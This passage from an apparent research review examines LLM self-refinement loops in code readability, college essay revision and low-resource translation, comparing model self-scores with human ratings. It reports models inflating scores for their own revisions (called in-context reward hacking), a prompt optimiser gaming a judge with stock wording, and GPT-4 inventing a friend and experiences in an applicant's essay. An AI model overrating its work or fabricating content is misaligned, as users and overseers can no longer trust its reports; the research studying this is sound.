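where s is the model's average "surprise" per token, a token being a word or a piece of one. Familiar code gets a higher score. Before calculating it, Archibald and Thijssen delete all comments, because ordinary English in the middle of code surprises the model and would lower the score. It is reasonable to guess that people also find familiar code easier to read. However, a loop that aims for this score is steering towards what a language model expects, and only human readers can show whether that is also what they want.

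### Developers compare rewrites with originals

The largest human study here supports the general claim that models can make code more readable, at least when the original has a known fault. For *Evaluating the Effectiveness of LLMs in Fixing Maintainability Issues in Real-World Projects*, Nunes, Nadi and colleagues (2025) collected 127 problems from ten open-source Java projects. SonarQube, a code-checking tool, had flagged each problem, for example because a method was too complex or contained a note about unfinished work. GitHub's Copilot Chat made one attempt at each problem. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, made two, one without worked examples and one with three. Of the 381 attempts, 136 removed the problem without breaking the program or adding a new problem.

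The readers were 45 computer science students, from undergraduates to doctoral students, who compared 51 of the successful fixes with the original methods. They saw the two versions in random order, imagined that they were maintaining the project, and chose the more readable one. They gave 153 ratings: 91 for the fix, 44 for the original and 18 for neither. The fix's win rate is therefore 59% if ties count against it, 65% if each tie counts as half a win, and 67% if ties are dropped. Counted by pairs, the fix was the most popular choice in 35 cases and the original in 7, with 4 judged equivalent and 5 split votes. (The abstract gives the resulting 68.63% as a share of participants, but it is the share of pairs.)

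Readers' preferences depended heavily on the kind of problem being fixed. Twelve of the pairs involved SonarQube's rules against commented-out code and "TODO" notes, where the usual fix was to delete the comment. Readers preferred the original in five of these pairs and the fix in four. In the other 39 pairs, where the model restructured code or removed repetition, they preferred the fix in 31 and the original in two. Twelve pairs are too few to settle whether readers welcome the deletions GPT-5.1 makes by default, but they give some reason to doubt it.

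Automatic results and readers' preferences also differed. Llama with worked examples fixed the most problems, 57 of 127, but readers preferred its version in only 9 of 18 pairs. Copilot Chat fixed 41 problems, and readers preferred its version in 14 of 16 pairs.

These results apply only to successful fixes, because the students never saw the nearly two thirds of attempts that had failed in some way. Nunes and colleagues were right to exclude broken code from a readability test, but a developer using these models would have had to find and discard it. Each fix also came from a single request, so the study provides no evidence about repeated revision.

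### Developers rate code from a loop

One study did ask developers about code produced by an iterative procedure. In *Automated Extract Method Refactoring with Open-Source LLMs*, Chand, Kilic and colleagues (2025) had five small open models take long Python functions and move parts of them into separate, well-named functions. The programs came from CodeNet, which Madaan and colleagues had also used. The procedure, called "recursive criticism and improvement", ran the program's tests and, if any failed, showed the model the errors and let it try again, for up to three attempts in all. The criticism concerned correctness and came from the tests, whereas in self-refinement it comes from the model.

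Nine developers with four to eight years of experience rated code for five programming problems. For each problem, they saw the original code and one rewrite from each of the three best models. They rated their agreement with statements such as "I can easily understand what this code does" from −2 (totally disagree) to +2 (totally agree). The originals averaged −0.13 on that statement, while the rewrites averaged 1.18 for Qwen2.5-Coder, 1.00 for CodeQwen1.5 and 0.87 for DeepSeek-Coder. The originals also scored below zero on how easy they would be to extend and debug.

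The developers were more cautious about accepting the changes. Asked whether they would accept a rewrite from an automated assistant, they rated Qwen2.5-Coder 0.93, CodeQwen1.5 0.49 and DeepSeek-Coder 0.29. The automatic measures did not reflect the wide gap between Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder. DeepSeek-Coder passed the tests on 83% of programs and Qwen2.5-Coder on 81%. Their functions averaged 6.2 and 5.6 lines respectively, down from 12.1 in the originals. Their cyclomatic complexity, a count of the separate paths through the code, was 3.5 and 3.3, down from 4.6.

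Chand and colleagues also note that developers rated CodeQwen1.5 above DeepSeek-Coder although it did worse on every automatic measure. The gap of 0.20 in acceptance between these two models could be due to chance. With nine developers and five problems, each average comes from 45 ratings with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so the standard error of a difference is about 0.7 × √(2/45), or 0.15, even if all the ratings are independent. The gap of 0.64 between Qwen2.5-Coder and DeepSeek-Coder probably isn't due to chance. Agreement between the developers was only fair, with an average kappa of about 0.30.

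Most of the code the developers rated was probably a first attempt. Qwen2.5-Coder passed the tests for 69% of programs on its first attempt and 81% by the end, so about 85% of its successful rewrites were first attempts. The proportion was the same for DeepSeek-Coder and about 74% for CodeQwen1.5. Unless the five problems in the survey were unusual, the high ratings mainly reflect code the models wrote without feedback.

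There is also little sign that the loop itself made the code more readable. The researchers compared it with giving each model a worked example and a single attempt. The loop produced more working programs for all five models, but its effects on length and complexity were inconsistent. Qwen2.5-Coder's functions were shorter with the loop (5.6 lines against 6.3), while DeepSeek-Coder's were slightly longer (6.2 against 5.8). The developers did not rate any of the single-attempt versions, so it is unknown whether they would have noticed a difference.

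### Better names in one pass

Both studies compared rewrites with code that had obvious room for improvement. *Improving the Readability of Automatically Generated Tests using Large Language Models* (Biagiola, Ghislotti and Tonella, 2024) set a higher standard by comparing a model's work with code that developers had written for well-known Java projects. The model started with tests from EvoSuite, a program that generates tests automatically with names such as `test1` and `stack0`, and changed only the names. In one example, `test1`, which adds too many items to a container of limited size, became `testPushCapacityExceeded`.

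Biagiola and colleagues asked ten professional developers to rate the readability of tests from −2 (very unreadable) to +2 (very readable). The developers were hired through a freelancing site after passing a short bug-finding task. Each rated 30 tests, six for each of five Java classes. One of the six was written by a developer, and the other five were EvoSuite tests renamed by different models. The developers found the renamed tests as readable as the developer-written ones, regardless of the model. Only five people rated each test, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed. The researchers also chose short tests and classes that were easy to understand. Nobody rated EvoSuite's unaltered tests, so the study doesn't measure how much the renaming helped.

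Even so, it is the best evidence that one of the 2023 proxy measures reflects something readers care about. It also helps explain why more rounds of renaming may be worth less than the first. Replacing `test1` with a description of the test gives the reader new information. When its instructions emphasised names, GPT-5.1 kept replacing one reasonable description with another, which mostly tells the reader nothing new.

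### The missing comparison between rounds

Developers have confirmed that a model's rewrite is often easier to read than a poor original, and that good renaming can bring machine-generated tests up to the standard of human-written ones. They did not compare a model's first rewrite with a later one in any of these three studies, so the studies don't show whether self-refinement adds anything to a single request for clearer code.

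The material for such a test already exists, because Peitek and colleagues have published all their programs. Readers would have plenty of changes to judge. If the later changes fell on lines at random, only about 54% of the lines in GPT-5.1's first rewrite would survive unchanged to the fifth (0.76 × 0.86 × 0.89 × 0.92). The study would not have to be large. If developers preferred the fifth version 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons, not counting ties, would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Nunes and colleagues collected 135 such ratings from one group of students.

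## Application essays: model scores compared with human scores

Pan and colleagues tested whether readers found later rewrites of college application essays better than earlier ones, a comparison missing from the studies of code. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 revised each essay five times, and both people and the model scored every version. GPT-3.5's scores for its own revisions rose well above the readers' scores, but stayed close to them when the model scored the essays without seeing the earlier rounds.

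### Three scores for every essay

The experiment started with 23 personal essays from a 2019 collection, so the applicants presumably wrote them without a chatbot. One model served as both judge and author. As judge, it commented on each essay and scored it out of 10 for Conventions (grammar, punctuation and editing), Depth (reflection and the development of ideas), Details (vivid description and explanation) and Style (the writer's voice and organisation). It also gave an overall score. As author, it rewrote the essay using the comments, the scores and the rubric.

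Each role could see either one or three earlier rounds, which makes four settings. With 23 essays in each setting, each model produced 92 series of revisions, for a total of 460 rewritten essays.

The human scores came from 23 people hired through Upwork, a freelancing site. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject, and had passed a trial on essays of known quality. Three of them scored each essay on the model's rubric. These readers were more independent than the raters in the 2023 dialogue experiment. None of them saw two versions from the same series, so they could not reward an essay for having improved. However, this meant that different people scored the different versions, which makes small improvements harder to detect.

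The third set of scores came from an outside judge. This was the same model with the same instructions, but it received one essay at a time, without earlier versions or comments.

### The gap between judge and readers

GPT-3.5 and the readers gave the original essays similar scores, so nearly all of the gap between their scores (G) developed during revision. The in-loop judge's scores rose well above the readers' and then levelled off, while the readers' scores fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues show these results in charts and give no table of averages, so the direction of the changes is clearer than their size.

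GPT-4 also scored its own revisions higher than the readers did, but here the readers' scores rose in the later rounds. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although two models are too few to establish a trend.

They call both results reward hacking, which they define as a significant divergence between the judge's scores and the readers'. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a clearer sign of trouble is a score that rises while an independent measure of quality falls. GPT-3.5 came close to this in the last round, when its scores held steady and the readers' dropped. GPT-4 did not, although the gap between its scores and the readers' also varied.

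Reward hacking usually refers to training, in which a model's parameters change to earn a higher score. In this essay experiment, the parameters stayed fixed and only the prompt text changed. At about the same time, Pan, Jones and colleagues (a different Pan) used the term in *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* for harmful side effects, such as posts that become more toxic as a model revises them to attract more engagement. Pan and colleagues' experiment instead compares two scores for the same goal.

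Other systems have shown the same weakness without any training. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a program that revised a model's instructions. The judge weighted certain terms heavily, and the revised instructions made the model begin every explanation with a stock preamble full of them. In what appears to be the same case, Wahi reports that the share of explanations the judge passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the model's precision in identifying defects did not change.

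### Grammar kept improving

For GPT-3.5, Conventions was the only part of the rubric on which both the judge's and the readers' scores kept rising. On Depth, Details and Style, the readers' scores stopped rising after the first rewrite or lost some of their gains in the last few rounds.

Two later studies of essays fit this pattern, although neither involved self-refinement. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, analysed scores that three readers gave to 24 essays by models and six by Korean students. The models' essays scored 18 points higher out of 100 on average. Spelling and suitably formal language accounted for 45% of that lead, and every model essay got full marks for spelling from every reader. The students did better on creative content and natural phrasing, but the readers agreed much less about those qualities.

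*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) covers nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme. A language model scored the essays, and those submitted after ChatGPT appeared scored much higher on grammar, style and clarity, with a smaller improvement in substance. The model's combined score correlated fairly well (0.70) with admissions officers' ratings.

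Grammar has rules that a model can apply and a reader can check, but people agree less about what makes a reflection deep, so a judge can more easily score it wrongly. The better grammar may also partly explain why GPT-3.5 scored the other items generously. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found that when a judge gives several scores in one response, as GPT-3.5 did here, the scores partly reflect a common overall impression. Asking for each score separately halved this effect.

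### An essay that stopped changing

Pan and colleagues publish one full series of revisions from each model. In GPT-3.5's series, a student describes how most of a choral speaking team missed practice, and how eating lunch with the members won them over. The in-loop judge scored the versions as follows.

| Version | Style | Depth | Details | Originality | Conventions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
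| Rewrite 1 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 | 9 |
| Rewrite 2 | 8 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Rewrite 3 (same text as rewrite 2) | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Rewrite 4 | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| Rewrite 5 | 8 | 8 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

(The published rubric does not list originality as a separate item.)

The first rewrite mostly changed the wording. The student's "I felt a shadow enveloping me" became "an overwhelming sense of disappointment lingered within me", which replaces an image with the name of a feeling. The judge had criticized the original for lacking vivid sensory description. The rewrite added hardly any, but the judge now praised the essay's vivid sensory description and raised its Details score from 5 to 8.

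In the second rewrite, GPT-3.5 changed more words in the opening paragraph and added two sentences at the end about building trust. The judge raised four of the five scores and offered only praise, even though it had been told to suggest improvements to every essay. With no advice to follow, GPT-3.5 then returned the same text word for word, despite being told not to copy.

The judge then repeated its previous praise, also word for word, and added suggestions for more detail about how the student built trust and more reflection on leadership. It lowered the Details score from 9 to 7 and the Depth score from 9 to 8. The essay had not changed, so a difference of a point or two between versions in this series means little.

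The fourth rewrite contained no new detail about building trust. It cut the student's joking last line about reaching the top three and added two general sentences about leadership and empathy. The judge raised the scores for Style, Depth and Details by a point each. The fifth rewrite added one more general sentence, and all three scores fell back. The judge's final comments still included a request for specifics about the lunches, a passage that had not changed since the first rewrite.

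The paper gives no human scores for this essay. Readers could plausibly like the last version less than the first rewrite, because its ending is longer and vaguer and has lost its joke.

GPT-4 made bolder changes to an essay of general advice about happiness. By the fifth rewrite, "Everyone longs to be happy" had become a sentence about "the grand waltz of life" and "the elusive butterfly of happiness". In response to the judge's request for personal examples, GPT-4 invented a lonely semester at college and a friend called Lisa who had learned to "dance in the rain". According to the judge, these stories made the essay more relatable, and the third rewrite received 10 out of 10 on every item.

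A real applicant could not honestly submit that essay. The rubric does not score truthfulness, and a reader who saw only one version could not tell that the stories had been added. If GPT-4 often invented such material, some of the improvement readers confirmed may have come from experiences the applicant never had.

The perfect scores also affect the comparison between the two models, because a model that already gives the top score can't raise its scores any further above the readers' scores. If GPT-4 often gave perfect scores, its closer agreement with readers in the later rounds is weak evidence that it was the better judge.

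### The same model without the history

The in-loop judge and the outside judge scored the same texts with the same instructions. Their tasks were identical for the original essays, which had no earlier versions or comments. In later rounds the in-loop judge could also see earlier versions and its own comments, and for GPT-3.5, only the in-loop judge's scores rose far above the readers'.

A fixed preference for one style therefore cannot be the whole explanation. The outside judge was also GPT-3.5, so if the model simply scored its own smooth phrasing higher than readers did, the outside judge would have done the same. This argument also weakens one of Pan and colleagues' explanations, that author and judge rely on the same shortcuts because they are the same model. Those shortcuts did not distort the outside judge's scores as much, so something in the history must have contributed.

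Readers may also have marked the rewrites down because they sounded like AI. Isley and colleagues report that five admissions officers gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, and that the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for the essays' measured quality and probable origin. But this is unlikely to explain the gap for GPT-3.5, because the outside judge's scores stayed close to the readers'.

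The outside judge's agreement with readers may not carry over to other models, since judges vary widely in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* found two models whose scores tracked human scores equally well but differed from each other by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. The control is convincing because the same model, with the same strictness, filled both roles.

The history shows the judge its earlier scores. It also shows that the text is a revision and that the author has followed the judge's advice. Each of these could raise a score. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two on 20 fixed texts. When told that a text was a revision and had previously scored below the pass mark, seven of eight judges scored it lower than they did without this information, by 0.41 points out of 5 for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for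 Claude 4.5 Sonnet. On this evidence, a low first score should have held GPT-3.5's later scores down. High earlier scores might keep later ones high, but the experiment did not test this.

Labelling a text as a revision did not seem to raise its score either. GPT-4.1 gave one piece of creative writing an average of 5.00 without the label and 4.80 with it. The judges in this experiment did not see earlier drafts or comments, so those are the more likely cause of GPT-3.5's inflated scores.

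*MaRGen* (2025), which describes a system for writing market research reports, raises the same suspicion about its in-loop judge, whose scores rose to a perfect 10 within four rounds. A model that compared versions without knowing their order still preferred the later ones, so expecting later versions to be better cannot explain all of the improvement. The only human check was a brief inspection.

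Conversation history can also make a newer model worse at finding mistakes. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, documents and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported errors that were real. A second review in the same session, with the first still visible, scored 21.7%, against 28.6% for a review in a fresh session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, which was not reliably different from the fresh-session score. The problem therefore seems to come from repeated reviewing in one session, which a judge also does in a loop that keeps its earlier reviews in context.

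### Does it matter what the author saw?

For GPT-3.5, the gap between the in-loop judge's scores and the readers' scores was clear when both roles were given one earlier round, and larger when both were given three. The gap was not statistically significant when one role was given one round and the other was given three.

Pan and colleagues hypothesize that a shared conversation history makes the author and judge roles more alike. As the conversation grows, the instructions that distinguish the roles make up a smaller part of the prompt, so both come to misread the rubric in the same way.

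This is hard to reconcile with what the judge could see. In the two settings where the judge received one earlier round, its prompt had the same form and did not indicate whether the author had received one round or three. Any effect of sharing must therefore have come through the essays themselves. An author that received the same earlier rounds as the judge would have to write text that this particular judge favors. This is possible, but the outside judge's evaluations don't indicate which features of the text it would favor.

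Chance is a plausible explanation for the difference between settings, because each had only 23 essays. If single ratings vary as much as assumed earlier, noise in the human scores alone could produce differences of up to half a point between settings. Finding a significant gap in one setting but not in another also doesn't show that the two gaps differ. The evidence that GPT-3.5 overrated its revisions in the loop is much stronger than the evidence that this depends on equal histories.

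### Newer models and other kinds of text

No later study appears to have repeated the whole experiment with current models, including human scores for every round and both kinds of judge. The closest is *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), in which a system repeatedly revised advice for rice growers in Japan. Crop scientists and a panel of language models rated the first version and ten revisions on seven criteria. Both groups' average scores rose in the early rounds and then fell. The models' average rose from 4.78 to 6.21 at round 4, then fell to 5.18 by round 10. As in the essay experiment, human readers rated the text lower after too many rounds, but here the model judges did too.

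Alexander's data-analysis projects allow a similar comparison between judges, though without human scores for the revisions. The graders whose feedback guided the rewriting raised their average mark by 17 points, from 59% to 76%, while the graders that had not written the project raised theirs by 15. The two averages cover slightly different sets of graders, but the small gap makes inflation on the scale that Pan and colleagues found unlikely. A grader can also check more in a project with data and code than in a personal essay.

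Newer evidence on polished prose is less reassuring. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, GPT-5.5 repeatedly rewrote abstracts with its randomness setting at zero. The first rewrite changed about 6% of an abstract's characters, and on average the text stopped changing after two or three rounds. A Gemini judge that compared three versions of ten abstracts still chose the tenth rewrite every time. It gave the first rewrite an average of 4.1 out of 5 for style and the tenth a 5. The small later edits may have justified the higher score, but no people rated them.

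Li, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-REVal* that both model and human evaluators rated research papers higher after they were revised in response to a model's reviews. However, the human evaluators did not share the model's preference for papers that a model had written from scratch. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) reports that readers tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had improved, especially for clarity, but preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases.

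Scientific writing may suit this kind of revision better than a personal essay, where readers are partly judging the writer's own voice. Starting from a human draft also affects the results, because the model has real mistakes to correct in the first round and can erase the writer's voice in later ones. If the loop started from the model's own draft, the early gain and the late decline might both be smaller.

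## Translation: measuring how much a model overrates its own revisions

Translation gives a writer less freedom than an essay does. A Yoruba sentence can have many good English translations, but they must all keep its meaning. Researchers can therefore check a model's revisions against a human translation (a reference) that shows this meaning. *Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used references to measure how far models overrate their own revised translations. The models tested are now obsolete, but the experiment shows clearly that a model's rating of its work can rise while the quality stays the same.

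### Four rats without diabetes

Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Gemini, LLaMA2-7B, Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE. Each model translated 100 sentences each from Yoruba, Igbo, Javanese and Armenian into English. The researchers avoided languages such as Chinese because GPT-4 already translated them almost as well as people did, which left little to improve.

In each of ten rounds, the model listed the errors in its translation, marked each as minor or major, and rewrote the translation to fix them. A minor error lowered the score by 1 point and a major error by 5. Scores ranged from 0 for a perfect translation to a minimum of −25. The model received only the latest version, not the full history. A rewrite replaced the current version only if the model gave it a higher score.

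One of the Yoruba sentences is about diabetes research. In the reference, the speaker reports having four-month-old mice that were once diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 produced these versions:

| Version | Main part of the translation | Human score | GPT-4's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 | 0 |
| Rewrite 1 | "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 | 2 |
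| Rewrite 2 | "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 | 11 |

The draft mistranslates four-month-old mice as four rats and reverses the result of the research. The two rewrites mostly replace words with synonyms ("At this point" becomes "Currently" and then "Presently") and correct neither error. GPT-4 still found no errors in the second rewrite.

### Bias and distance skewness

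Xu and colleagues define a model's bias as the average difference between its scores and the true scores:

Bias = (1/n) Σᵢ (E[θ̂ᵢ] − θᵢ)

Here n is the number of translations, θᵢ is the true score of translation i, and E[θ̂ᵢ] is the score the model would give it on average. A positive bias means the model overrates its work. When people supply the true scores, the bias equals the judge-human gap.

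An average can hide a lopsided pattern. Suppose a model overrates nine translations by 1 point each and underrates a tenth by 9 points. Its bias is zero, although it overrated almost everything. Xu and colleagues therefore add a second statistic, distance skewness:

dSkew = 1 − Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / Σᵢⱼ |xᵢ + xⱼ − 2γ|

Each x is the model's scoring error on one translation, γ is the centre (here zero), and the sums run over all pairs. The upper sum measures how far the errors are from each other, and the lower sum how far they are from each other's mirror images across zero. If the errors are symmetric around zero, the two sums are equal and the statistic is 0. If every error is the same non-zero number, the upper sum is 0 and the statistic is 1. For the ten translations in the invented example, the statistic is 0.44.

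Distance skewness does not show whether a model overrates or underrates its own translations. Gemini at first underrated its translations from Javanese and later overrated them, so its skewness fell and then rose.

### Checking the scores

For most of the results, the true scores came from BLEURT, a program that estimates quality by comparing a translation with the reference. BLEURT's scores run from about 0 to 1, so the researchers converted them to the scale from −25 to 0 by matching their percentiles with those of human scores for 28,125 other translations. This conversion preserves the scores' order, so an error in it would affect the size of the bias more than the direction of any change in quality.

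The bias of all six models grew over the ten rounds. GPT-4's and Gemini's scores for their own translations rose, but BLEURT scores showed no matching improvement. This evidence is imperfect because BLEURT compares a translation with a reference translation and doesn't use the original sentence. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal, 2026) points out that a reference is only one valid translation, so a score based on it can penalise a faithful translation that uses different words. Since revision changes the wording, the BLEURT scores may not reflect some real improvements.

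A graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models, before revision and after ten rounds.

| Model | Human score | Model's own score | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.92 → −0.52 | 8.06 → 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.61 → −0.03 | 19.6 → 21.9 |
| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.92 → −0.72 | 9.62 → 17.6 |

(Gemini's two scores before revision imply a bias of 8.38, not the published 9.62, so its bias may have grown by slightly more than the table shows.)

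The score GPT-4 gave its own translations rose by 6.4 points, while the human score fell by 0.1. GPT-3.5's bias grew the least, but only because it had already given almost perfect scores to drafts that the student rated near the bottom of the scale.

Only one student annotated the translations, so we can't tell how closely another person would have agreed. The student also compared the translations with the English reference, so this check has some of the same weaknesses as BLEURT. But chance is unlikely to explain the result. If the change in a sentence's score has a standard deviation of 5 points, the standard error of the average over 50 sentences is 5/√50, or about 0.7. The student could have missed an improvement of 1 point, but is unlikely to have missed one of 6 or 8.

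### How the loop selects scoring errors

In the essay experiment by Pan and colleagues, GPT-3.5's scores rose far above the readers' only when the model could see earlier versions and comments. The translation models did not have that history, but their scores still became inflated. The rule for accepting rewrites is a likely cause.

Write the model's score for a text as s = q + e, where q is the text's true quality and e is the scoring error. A rewrite with quality q′ and error e′ replaces the current version if

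(q′ − q) + (e′ − e) > 0.

A rewrite can pass this test because it is better or because the model overrates it more. If the model can't improve the translation, a rewrite can pass only by being overrated more. A low score leads to another attempt, but no later rewrite can beat a perfect score. The loop can therefore continue until it produces a wording in which the model detects no errors, as in the rats example.

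This effect can be large. Suppose a draft and its ten rewrites are equally good, and the model's scoring errors are independent, with a standard deviation of 4 points. The highest-scoring version will then be overrated by about 6.4 points (1.59 × 4) more than an average version, which is as much as GPT-4's score rose. The true effect would be smaller, because successive rewrites are similar and their errors are therefore not independent. Still, a model could inflate its scores considerably this way without being biased toward its own work.

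Xu and colleagues also tested selection without rewriting. Each of three models produced up to 32 translations of each Yoruba sentence and picked the one it scored highest. LLaMA2-7B's bias rose from 8.75 with one translation to 20.9 with 32, DeepSeekMoE's from 14.8 to 18.5, and Mixtral's from 12.4 to 18.5.

An experiment with newer models shows the same pattern. *MITRA-Swarm* (Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues, 2026) used Google's Gemma models to translate 1,000 Sanskrit verses into English. The in-loop judge was also a Gemma model, and the outside judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o mini.

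| Method | Outside judge's score (out of 100) | In-loop judge's score minus outside judge's |
|---|---|---|
| One translation | 85.27 | 2.84 |
| Self-refinement | 85.39 | 5.65 |
| Best of five translations | 85.58 | 6.79 |

Self-refinement raised the in-loop judge's score by about 2.9 points, but the outside judge's score rose by only 0.1, which is within the noise. Bhardwaj and colleagues call the difference between the judges self-preference. But a constant preference for Gemma's writing would have added about the same amount in each row, and the difference was largest where the judge had the most versions to choose from, five translations that had not been revised. Those five were also generated with more randomness, so the comparison isn't perfectly clean. No people scored the verses.

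Choosing translations by a judge's score can inflate that score even when the judge did not write them. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, used the judge Prometheus 2 to choose among 20 translations by another model. The judge's average score rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the score from COMET, a separate program for rating translations, fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

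### Own style or unnoticed errors?

Selection explains how scoring errors accumulate, but not why the model makes them. Xu and colleagues suggest that models give higher scores to text in their own style. To test this, they took 100 translations from Yoruba by Madlad400-10b, a dedicated translation system, and asked GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini to reword them without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini had scored the original translations lower than BLEURT did. BLEURT scored the paraphrases lower than the originals, but the models scored them higher, and the bias of all three rose.

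This result could mean that the models favor their own style, but it could also mean that they miss lost meaning. If a model's score stays the same while the translation gets worse, its bias rises even if it doesn't favor any style. Having GPT-4 and Gemini score each other's paraphrases could separate the two explanations, but Xu and colleagues don't report doing this. If each model overrated only its own paraphrases, that would suggest it favors its own style. If it overrated both sets equally, that would mean it misses errors or favors a style that the models share.

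Paraphrasing probably damaged the meaning. In *Iterative Translation Refinement with Large Language Models* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3.5 repeatedly paraphrased translations without seeing the source text, and in almost every case the automatic scores fell with each round. In *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (Tan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 was told to rewrite literary translations without the source text but to keep the meaning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as an outside judge, scored the rewrites 2.0 points higher for fluency and 3.8 points lower for accuracy.

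Models may also miss such damage. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found in *Lost in the Source Language* that language models judged translations more accurately when they had a reference translation, but that seeing the original text sometimes made their judgments worse. A model that misreads a Yoruba word while translating may well misread it again while checking the translation.

In another task in *Pride and Prejudice*, the models had to write a short text containing about 30 given words, such as "priest", "cupcake" and "plaster", and then list any they had left out. A program checked whether every word was there. GPT-3.5 included all the words in about 2% of its first drafts and 20% of its texts by the fifth round, after which progress stalled. Its own estimate of its success rose faster than the real figure. GPT-4 started at about 40% and overrated itself more than GPT-3.5 did in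 the early rounds, because it had only a few missing words left to find. Whether a word is missing is not a matter of style or taste, so these errors look like failures to detect missing words.

Tan and colleagues measured the probability DeepSeek-V3 assigned to its own translations before and after four rounds of revision. The average log-probability per token rose by 0.057 without the source text as context and fell by 0.175 with it. They conclude that revision moves a translation towards the model's preferred way of writing more than towards the meaning of the source. The rise supports the claim about style. The fall is weaker evidence of lost meaning, because the model wrote its drafts by choosing the most probable token at each step given the source, so almost any later change would lower that probability.

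Both explanations may be partly right. Tests outside revision have also given mixed results. *FiRE* (2026) found that GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B favoured their own translations more than human annotators did, and *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found that three newer models each ranked their own translations first. However, *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) found no such preference in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

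### Better feedback and larger models

The 2024 experiment also tested whether the models could correct their errors when another model identified them. That model, InstructScore, compares a translation with a reference translation. It gave the location, type and severity of each error, but not the correct wording. Over five rounds, the translations of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini all improved according to BLEURT, and InstructScore's scores were much less inflated than the models' own.

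With this feedback, GPT-4 changed the rats to mice in its first rewrite and made them four months old in its second. The human score rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1. GPT-4 could evidently translate most of the sentence correctly, and had lacked the information about where it was wrong. (It may also have met this sentence in training, since the test set is public.)

The method is no longer self-refinement, and it requires a correct reference translation, which a real user wouldn't have. The measured gain may also be too large. InstructScore and BLEURT both compare a translation with the reference, so feedback from one will tend to push the text towards what the other scores highly. Pombal and colleagues found that choosing translations with one scorer also inflated their scores from related scorers.

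When LLaMA2 revised its translations from Yoruba, the bias of the 70-billion-parameter version levelled off after the fifth round, while that of the 7- and 13-billion versions kept growing. Larger models may judge their own work more accurately, but this comparison covers only one model family and one language. A smaller bias also doesn't show that the translations improved.

### Professional translators on accuracy and fluency

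In the original experiment, UniEval, a program that rates several qualities of a text, gave steadily higher scores for fluency and understandability to translations from Yoruba by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini. GPT-4's English became smoother but still contained the same mistakes. No people rated these two qualities, but later work on other languages has tested the same pattern with human readers.

Tan and colleagues hired professional translators to assess revised literary translations in seven language pairs, most of them from English into a widely spoken language. The translators marked errors and gave each text an overall score out of 100. The table shows how these scores changed when a model simply tried to improve its translation.

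| Model | Score based on errors | Overall impression | Accuracy | Fluency | Style and terminology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | +12.2 | +3.7 | +3.0 | +4.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | +4.4 | +1.3 | −2.3 | +2.2 | +4.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +7.8 | +3.1 | −0.6 | +1.6 | +6.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | +5.6 | +2.0 | −1.2 | +0.7 | +6.5 |

The translators confirmed an overall gain for every model, although accuracy fell for three of the four. The outside judge had not exaggerated the improvement, since its scores for the same models rose by 2.0 to 5.8 points after four rounds, less than the human gains on the error-based score. The human gains were smaller for all four models when the models had to list the errors before rewriting, as in the Yoruba experiment.

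These results favour revision more than those of 2024 did, and there are several possible reasons. The newer models were stronger and worked with languages they handled better. Each rewrite replaced the previous version, so no rule favoured versions the model overrated. Style also matters more in a novel than in a news sentence. The languages may matter most, because Chen and colleagues had already found in 2023 that when GPT-3.5 translated between Chinese and English, people preferred its revisions to its drafts for overall quality.

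In a separate test, translators compared about 100 passages by DeepSeek-V3 before and after revision, shown in no fixed order. For fluency, they chose the revision 76.5% of the time and the draft 2.0%, with 21.6% ties, so the revision won 97.5% of decided comparisons. For accuracy, they chose the revision 50.0% of the time and the draft 15.7%, with 34.3% ties, so the revision won 76% of decided comparisons. Nearly all of that accuracy advantage came from Spanish, where the revision won 37 of 40 decided comparisons, compared with 14 of 27 in German. The translators who marked individual errors across all seven language pairs had found this model's translations slightly less accurate after revision. Revision may have helped accuracy more in Spanish than elsewhere, or the smoother Spanish may have made the translations seem more accurate than they were.

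## Whether judges favour their own style or better text

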